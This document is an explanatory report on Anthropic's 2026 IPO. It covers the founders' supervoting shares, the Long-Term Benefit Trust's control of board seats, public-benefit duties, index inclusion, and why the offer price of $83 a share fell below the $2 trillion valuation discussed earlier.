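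Without this share, the founders would have little voting power. Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of Anthropic, according to a report by The Information cited in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. The founders have also promised to give away most of their wealth, and Lichtenberg calculated that they could give away 98% of their shares and still keep control. Anthropic justified the arrangement by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026) reported.

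Existing shareholders were asked to approve the plan in September, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explained that, before the listing, investors holding preferred shares elected one director, Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital. Those investors have lost that right. The general vote, which the founders control, now fills the seat.

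Power is more concentrated at SpaceX than at Anthropic, because Elon Musk alone holds SpaceX's decisive extra votes. At Anthropic, four of the founders must agree, and the trust still chooses most of the board.

### What a holder of 1% could do

Suppose a pension fund owns 1% of the Class A shares and proposes that Anthropic publish the agreement that governs the trust. The fund has 1% of 49.9%, or about 0.5% of the general vote. If every shareholder votes, there are three possibilities:

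- **The founders oppose the proposal.** It fails with at least 50.1% against, even if every other shareholder supports it.
- **The founders support it.** It passes, whatever the fund does.
- **The founders can't agree.** The Class F votes follow the Class A votes, so the fund in effect has 1% of the whole vote, and the proposal passes if most Class A votes favour it.

The fund therefore matters only when the founders are divided, and it has no vote on the trust's four directors. The prospectus warned Class A holders that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

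Buying 1% of the Class A shares would bring little influence and cost more than $9 billion at the offer price of $83. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into its own charitable fund, which implies about 17 billion shares in total. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%. Amazon's 12% limit presumably uses a fully diluted count. Together, the two companies and the charitable fund hold about a third of all shares, and theirs carry no votes. On these figures, 1% of Class A is roughly 110 million shares.

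### How the trustees get their seats

Four of the trust's five seats were filled when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October. In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, published that month, Kahn (2026) expected the IPO to put more pressure on Anthropic's governance.

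Trustees choose new trustees by majority vote. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and must tell the board's nominating committee before they appoint anyone.

No shareholder or public official can vote out a trustee. In an interview for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." He also noted that the founders helped choose the first trustees, which could preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

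### Why four seats of seven may not be a majority

In October, Reed Hastings of Netflix, Vas Narasimhan of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft, held three of the trust's four board seats. The fourth had been empty since May. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Razavi, so the board could split three to three. Under the charter in force on 7 October, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. If that rule still applied after the listing, Dario Amodei could break a tie against the trust's three directors until the trustees filled the empty seat.

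The trust also has less control over one of its four seats. If it chooses a director for that seat, or removes one without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can reject the decision and send it to a vote of employees, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by the Chinese site ifeng in *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). This is presumably one of the limited matters on which Class E shares vote.

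Daniela Amodei, a founder, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls most of the board. The exemption allows Amodei to help challenge one of the trust's choices.

In a serious dispute, the trust could therefore be sure of choosing three directors and the founders three, while Anthropic's staff might decide the seventh. Many employees joined because of the company's mission, but they also have a lot of money in its shares.

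### What the trust can block

*Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can block important decisions under rules that Anthropic has not disclosed. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) says the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. Both accounts can be right if the trust blocks decisions through the directors it elects.

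The earlier charter supports this reading. It required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. loops inferred that the notice was meant to give the trust time to stop the action through its directors.

Suppose Anthropic's executives want to release a model that the trustees consider dangerous. The trustees can advise against it and ask the directors to intervene. Under Delaware law the board has the final say over the company's business, so a majority of directors could block the release. If the directors refused, the trustees could replace some of them. But a dispute over the weaker seat might go to the staff, and the model could be on sale by then.

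Frazier had not seen any explicit requirement for executives to leave such a decision to the board. OpenAI has a clearer rule, at least on paper, that lets a safety committee of its controlling foundation halt a release. A similar rule at Anthropic would probably improve safety more than adding another trustee, because the trust can use its power over directors only if it learns of the danger in time.

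Using that power could also be difficult. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned four days later after employees revolted and investors pressured the board. Most of the directors who had removed him left. Anthropic's trustees might face the same reaction if they replaced directors to stop a profitable product.

### How the trust's powers can change

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) described the trust as a "modest experiment" and set out several ways to amend it. The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change. The trustees and directors could also do so until the trust gained the right to elect most of the board. A large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would grow over time.

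The third route alarmed some people who cared about the mission. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a forum post written before the IPO, pointed out that shareholders might be able to override the trustees. Anthropic had not published the trust agreement by early October 2026, so outsiders could not check how large a majority an override would need. Under the charter, nobody could convert the trust's special share into ordinary shares without the trust's consent, and loops presumed that any override was in the unpublished agreement.

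If the override still exists and uses the general vote, the IPO has changed who can use it. If it takes 75% of the vote, outside shareholders could not reach that without the founders. The founders would need another 24.9%, about half of the Class A votes, and they already own some of those. The danger to the trust would then come from the founders and investors acting together, perhaps because both wanted to release a product that the trust's directors had stopped.

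Anthropic has also planned for the trust losing its share. Even if someone with no commitment to the mission obtained the share, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, KSL reports.

### What public benefit status requires

Directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's public purpose. Delaware law does not specify how much weight each should get. Directors meet this duty if their decision is informed, they have no personal interest in it, and a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve it. They must also report to shareholders at least every two years on how the company has pursued its purpose.

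This gives Anthropic's directors wide discretion. They could defend holding back a profitable model as protection for the public, or defend releasing it by arguing that patients and businesses needed it or that the revenue would pay for safety research. A court would be unlikely to overrule either decision.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. Someone harmed by Claude might have an ordinary claim for damages, but could not demand that the directors give more weight to the public. At a private company, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares, or about $19 billion worth at Anthropic's May valuation. At a listed company, they need only $2 million worth, which is about 24,000 Anthropic shares at the offer price.

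The IPO therefore made it much easier for shareholders to sue over the directors' duty to balance the three interests. New York City's pension funds, with their stake of about $7 million, could not have sued alone before the listing, but a modest holding of listed shares would now be enough. Recovering money from the directors would still be hard because, unless a company's charter says otherwise, a failure to balance the interests does not count as bad faith or disloyalty.

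### Too little power for shareholders, or too much

Pension officials object that investors can't hold Anthropic's managers to account. Levine and his colleagues asked SpaceX for one vote per share, or at least an end date for the extra votes, and Anthropic offers neither. If the founders manage the company badly, outside shareholders can't replace any of the directors.

Past returns give this objection only limited support. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter showing that technology companies that have listed since 1980 with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders can most easily insist on extra votes when investors are very eager to buy, so the better companies may be the ones that get them. Three-year returns also can't show what happens when a founder stays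 too long.

Defenders of the mission fear the opposite, that shareholders will push the company to put profit first. The founders' control through the Class F share greatly reduces this danger, as long as they don't put profit first themselves. Each founder held about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price, and would still have about $4 billion at stake after giving away 80%.

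Some of the arrangements help with both problems, while others help with one at the expense of the other:

| Arrangement | Holding managers to account | Protecting the mission |
|---|---|---|
| The trust elects most directors | Helps: the board can dismiss the chief executive | Helps: trustees have no shares |
| Amazon and Google have no votes | Helps: they can't vote for contracts that favour themselves | Helps: rival AI developers have less influence |
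| Founders have 50.1% | Hurts | Helps, if the founders put the mission first |
| Shareholders can override the trust, if this survives | Helps | Hurts |
| Directors serve three-year terms after Class F ends | Hurts: replacing them takes longer | Helps: a hostile buyer also has to wait |
| A founder sits on the nominating committee | Hurts | Hurts: she can help challenge a trust appointment |

The trust is the most useful of these to both sides. A pension fund that thinks Dario Amodei is wasting money can't vote him out, but four directors could dismiss him for that or for being reckless. However, the trustees' job is to protect the balance between profit and the public good, and they don't answer to investors. They would have a clear reason to act against a reckless chief executive but much less reason to act against a careful one who ran the business badly, so pension funds still need some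 power of their own.

Publishing the full trust agreement would help both investors and defenders of the mission, with little downside. They would learn whether investors or anyone else could override the trustees, and how easily.

The two groups' interests will diverge more sharply when most of the founders have left. The Class F share will then end, and Class A holders will control the general vote. But they will still elect only three of the seven directors, and the three-year terms will slow them down. The trust's share has no end date, so the trust may eventually have more influence than it does under the founders.

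### Owners who did not choose to buy

An investor who dislikes these terms can offer less or refuse to buy. An index fund generally can't, because its manager has promised investors the return of the index. If Anthropic made up 1% of an index and its shares rose 60%, a fund that left it out would lag the index by 0.6 percentage points. That is a large gap for a fund whose customers chose it to match the index for a very low fee.

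Under the fast-entry rules reported before the listing, funds that track FTSE Russell's or Nasdaq's indexes might have to buy Anthropic shares in November or December 2026. These rules had already applied to SpaceX, as Axios had predicted in June. The S&P 500 has a 12-month wait, so Anthropic could not join it until at least November 2027. That index has also traditionally required a profit under standard accounting rules, which could delay entry further.

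Anthropic's voting structure might have caused a problem at FTSE Russell. In 2017 the index provider introduced a rule that shareholders who are free to trade must hold more than 5% of a company's votes. The 1,127 million shares sold in the IPO were about a tenth of Class A, by the rough count above, so they carried about 5% of the general vote. If the rule still applied in November 2026, Anthropic was close to the minimum at first but would clear it easily as early investors and staff became free to sell.

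Pension trustees can tell their managers to exclude a company, but someone whose workplace retirement plan offers a few index funds usually has to give up a whole fund to avoid one company. The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy’s Financing Web* (2026) points out that even people who own no AI shares are not fully protected from an AI downturn.

Founder control is a bigger problem for index investors than for most other shareholders. Index investors can't easily sell when they lose confidence in a company, so they depend more on their votes, and at Anthropic those votes matter only if the founders disagree with each other. The right to sue over the balancing duty is one of the few powers index investors have that the founders can't override by voting.

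## Whether the doubts and the calls changed the price or the date

Investors accepted these weak voting rights on 18 November, when Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each. This valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, as Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*. That was a quarter less than the $2 trillion people had been discussing in early October, and close to what the doubting investors had suggested. The officials did not get the delay they wanted.

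### From $2 trillion to $83 a share

The price under discussion fell twice. After the investor meeting of 14 October, it dropped to $1.4–1.5 trillion, although Cape Fear Advisors still gave $2 trillion as the reported price on 29 October. On 5 November, the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange, fell 6.4%. Prospective buyers were soon discussing $1.2–1.3 trillion, according to a Reuters report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026).

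Anthropic's own figures first came out by accident on Monday 9 November, when a representative emailed bankers a document offering about 866.7 million shares at $70–80 each. The representative then wrote again to say the pricing figures were incorrect. The Information reported that the company's outside lawyers had sent the wrong documents. The prospectus filed the next day offered 825 million shares at $70–78, so Anthropic and the selling shareholders could raise at most $64.4 billion, compared with $69.3 billion under the emailed terms. The difference may have been a last-minute cut, or the lawyers may have sent an old draft.

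The prospectus of 17 November still gave a range of $70–78 a share, but a day later, after the roadshow, Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 and increased the offering to 980 million shares. Companies rarely raise both the price and the number of shares unless investors have ordered far more shares than are on sale.

The IPO raised $93.5 billion in the end, of which Anthropic received $91.6 billion. Seven technology companies bought another $26.0 billion of non-voting shares at the IPO price in a private placement, which brought Anthropic's total to $117.6 billion before fees. The seven were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC.

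The figures for comparing Anthropic's IPO with SpaceX's depend on whether the banks' extra shares are counted. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* compares $81.3 billion for Anthropic with $75 billion for SpaceX, excluding those shares. Including them, the totals are $93.5 billion and $86 billion.

### Why one price range gave several valuations

*How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the price range of $70–78 a share led to headline valuations from $968 billion to $1.405 trillion. The prospectus gave no valuation, so reporters calculated their own from different share counts.

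| Shares counted | Number | Valuation at $78 |
|---|---|---|
| All classes outstanding after the IPO | 13.09 billion | $1.02 trillion |
| The same, plus employees' options and stock units | 15.93 billion | $1.24 trillion |
| Fully diluted count reported on 26 October | 16.94 billion | $1.32 trillion |
| Fully diluted count implied by the highest headline | 18.0 billion | $1.405 trillion |

Bot Mutiny took the first count, 13,086,672,593 shares, from the prospectus of 10 November. That count gives the reported $1.02 trillion at the top of the price range and $968 billion at the midpoint of $74. The prospectus also lists the shares in the second row, including 1.77 billion that option holders can buy and 1.07 billion that staff will receive as their stock units vest.

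The $1.3 trillion figure matches the third count, from EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s June Share Price Supports an Implied Value Near $998 Billion* (2026). The fourth count is larger by about 1.1 billion shares, roughly the number Anthropic was about to sell to the public and the seven companies, so the October count probably left out the new shares. Even after including the options and stock units in the prospectus, a gap of about 2 billion shares remains between the second count and the fourth. Notes that had not yet turned into shares may explain part of it.

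Published figures for Anthropic's market value still disagreed after the listing. Around midday on 19 November, Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* showed $1.27 trillion at $96 a share, although newspapers had reported $1.5 trillion at the lower price of $83. Google's figure was based on about 13.2 billion shares, close to the narrowest count.

The same page listed 7.58 billion shares outstanding, probably counting only Class A shares. If so, the public bought about 15% of that class and got about 7% of the general vote, so Anthropic would have met FTSE Russell's 5% minimum from the start.

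Investors in October were most likely thinking of a fully diluted share count, as is usual for private companies. The May funding round supports this. Its valuation of $965 billion, divided by the 16.94 billion shares in the October count, gives $57 a share, and EconoTimes' figures imply a share price of about $59 in June. The table below therefore converts the October and November valuations using 18.0 billion shares. It leaves out the extra shares Anthropic sold at the final pricing, which would raise the later valuations by about 2%.

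| Date in 2026 | Price per share | Valuation, 18.0 billion shares | Valuation, 13.1 billion shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early October, hoped-for price | $111 | $2.00 trillion | $1.46 trillion |
| After the 14 October meeting | $78–83 | $1.4–1.5 trillion | $1.02–1.09 trillion |
| After 5 November | $67–72 | $1.2–1.3 trillion | $0.87–0.95 trillion |
| 10 November, price range | $70–78 | $1.26–1.40 trillion | $0.92–1.02 trillion |
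| 18 November, offer price | $83 | $1.49 trillion | $1.09 trillion |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | $2.01 trillion | $1.46 trillion |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $1.75 trillion | $1.27 trillion |
| Week of 23 November, low | $73.85 | $1.33 trillion | $0.97 trillion |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | $1.92 trillion | $1.39 trillion |
| 3 December, high | $123.18 | $2.22 trillion | $1.61 trillion |

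On the same share count, the top of the range was 30% below October's $2 trillion, and the offer price was 25% below it. November's $1.02 trillion makes the price look as if it had halved because it was based on a different share count. The doubters' $1.5 trillion seems unlikely to have covered only the 13.1 billion shares outstanding. That would have been about $115 a share, and Anthropic would have sold shares for much less than the doubters were willing to pay.

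### The first weeks of trading

The first trade, at $111.50, briefly valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). Within about half an hour, the price had fallen to near $97. It also closed near $97, 17% above the offer price, while the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3% that day (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat*, 2026).

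The next day was worse, and the S&P 500 and the Dow had now joined the Nasdaq in a correction, usually a fall of at least 10% from a recent peak (Venema, *Nasdaq Dives 1,261 Points as Anthropic, AI Stocks Sink*, 2026). In the following week Anthropic's shares fell as low as $73.85, 11% below the offer price (AiSeek, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*, 2026). They then gained 11% on Friday 27 November and 16% on Monday 30 November. On 3 December they reached $123.18, a record at the time (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise*, 2026).

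Within about two weeks, investors valued the company at both $1.3 trillion and $2.2 trillion, although it had published no new quarterly accounts. Few of its shares were available to trade, which tends to make a price volatile. By 12:17 on the first day, investors had traded 312 million shares, more than a quarter of the number sold in the IPO. These prices are therefore poor evidence on whether $1.5 trillion or $2 trillion was the better estimate in October.

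### Why the offer price was below $2 trillion

Part of the fall in price may only reflect that the earlier figure was what existing backers hoped for, while the later one was what prospective buyers offered. Nobody is known to have made a firm offer at $2 trillion, so Anthropic may never have been able to sell at that price.

**Slower growth** is the best-supported explanation for the cut. Investors learned of it on 14 October, and the lower figures appeared the next day, three weeks before the worst of the sell-off. It can also explain the size of the cut. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that if the third quarter's slowdown continued, a buyer at $2 trillion would earn only 2.2% to 4.5% a year over ten years, less than the roughly 5% available on US government bonds. Buying at $1.5 trillion would add almost 3 percentage points a year, raising the return to about 5% to 7.5%, which would at least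 match the bonds.

The market-wide sell-off probably explains most of the second step, in which the middle of the range under discussion fell by about 14%, from $1.45 trillion to $1.25 trillion. That was more than twice the fall in the Nasdaq 100, but shares in a young, fast-growing company usually move much more than the index. On 30 November, for example, Anthropic rose almost 16% while the Nasdaq Composite rose 1.45% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher*, 2026).

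By 18 November the price had recovered from this second step, but the market had not. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that US indexes hit seven-month lows the day after the pricing. The sell-off therefore seems to have affected the price range more than the final price, though buyers might have paid more than $83 in a calmer market.

**The cost of AI spending** is hard to separate from either of these. Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion of commitments on 2 November, three days before the market's sharpest fall, and investors may have sold AI shares partly because they doubted that developers could pay such bills. On 4 December, doubts about one developer's growth spread to the whole industry's spending. Shares in suppliers such as Oracle, Broadcom and CoreWeave fell sharply after reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue had been stuck at about $50 billion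 for two months (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries*, 2026). However, Anthropic's buyers knew the full size of its commitments by 10 November and still paid more than the top of the price range eight days later.

Politics has much weaker support as an explanation. Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, two days before the market fell, so the timing fits. But investors who publicly explained their caution gave other reasons. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) quotes Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, calling the valuation "too rich for our tastes". He cited uncertainty about the size of the market and about "moats" (lasting advantages over competitors). Ken Fisher, the founder of Fisher Investments, advised people to think twice because there are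 often better times to buy a company's shares long after its IPO. The article quotes neither man on AI safety or the officials' letters.

Safety warnings do not seem to have lowered the final price either. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, and SOC Investment Group urged investors to be cautious. Over the next eight days, demand pushed the price above the range. Some buyers may have welcomed the threshold announcement, because faster research could mean better products.

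**Deliberate underpricing** is the last possible cause. Banks often set the offer price below what they expect the market to pay, which rewards their clients and makes a first-day fall less likely. US IPOs since 1980 have risen by nearly 20% on average on their first day, so Anthropic's 17% rise was ordinary. By the close of the first day, buyers in the IPO had gained about $16 billion, most of which would have gone to Anthropic if it had sold the shares at $97.17.

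On that measure, underpricing could account for about half of the gap between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion. But the estimate depends entirely on which day's price is used. The same calculation at the following week's low would have suggested that Anthropic had charged too much.

These causes came too close together to separate completely by timing. The disappointing growth figures arrived within a day of a sharp fall in CoreWeave's shares. In November, the third-quarter accounts, the election, METR's report and the 6.4% fall all came within four days. Slower growth was probably the main reason for the first step, and the sell-off was probably the main reason for the second, but giving each cause a share of the $500 billion would be false precision.

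The lower price cost Anthropic less than one might expect from that number. Anthropic sold about 1,417 million shares to raise $117.6 billion. At $111 a share, it would have had to sell about 1,060 million to raise the same amount, so the lower price meant existing shareholders gave up roughly an extra 2% of the company.

### Whether the calls moved the date

Anthropic had aimed to list just before the elections of 3 November, but by the time Levine wrote, it was too late. Even if the company had published its prospectus on the day of his letter, the 15-day rule would have delayed the roadshow until 29 October. After a week of meetings, it would have set its price on about 5 November.

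Anthropic was already aiming for mid-November before the letter. When it published the prospectus on 26 October, EconoTimes reported a target of the week starting 16 November. The roadshow began on 10 November, 15 days after publication, which was as soon as the rule allowed. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported the next day that Anthropic planned to set the price on 18 November, and it did so. The company was probably not seriously considering a pause, since it kept to the shortest permitted timetable even during a sell-off that gave it a good excuse to wait.

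SOC's September request is harder to rule out as a cause, because it came before the target date moved from just before the elections to just after them. But nothing connects the request to the move, and SOC went to the banks in October because Anthropic was pressing ahead.

### Whether the calls changed the terms

The officials' main complaint about SpaceX's governance had been its unequal voting rights, and Anthropic did not change its own voting structure after the letters. The covers of the October prospectus, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and the amendment of 17 November describe the founders' 50.1% and the trust's power over four directors in the same terms. The only difference in that passage is that Anthropic would create the employees' Class E shares immediately before the IPO closed instead of when it closed. Rijo also found the governance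 structure unchanged in the November amendment.

Anthropic added information that its critics wanted, including the third-quarter accounts, the total of its commitments and the new text on its safety threshold. US limits on how old the figures in a prospectus can be are a simpler explanation for the added accounts than the letters are. Under those limits, accounts that ended on 30 June would have become too old around 12 November, a week before the listing.

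The total of the commitments can't have been a response to Elizabeth Warren's questions, because the October prospectus already had a blank space for it the day before she wrote. It is less clear whether Levine's letter prompted the safety text. Anthropic's own policy and METR's review gave it good reasons to add the text, but its lawyers had presumably also read the letter. If investors later sued over a safety failure, they could use such a letter to argue that the company had known the subject mattered to them.

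Despite Warren's concerns, the private placement increased Anthropic's ties to companies that both invest in it and supply it, including Google, Microsoft and Broadcom. Parekh also reported that Anthropic set aside 20% of its offering for small investors, the group Warren had wanted to protect when SpaceX listed.
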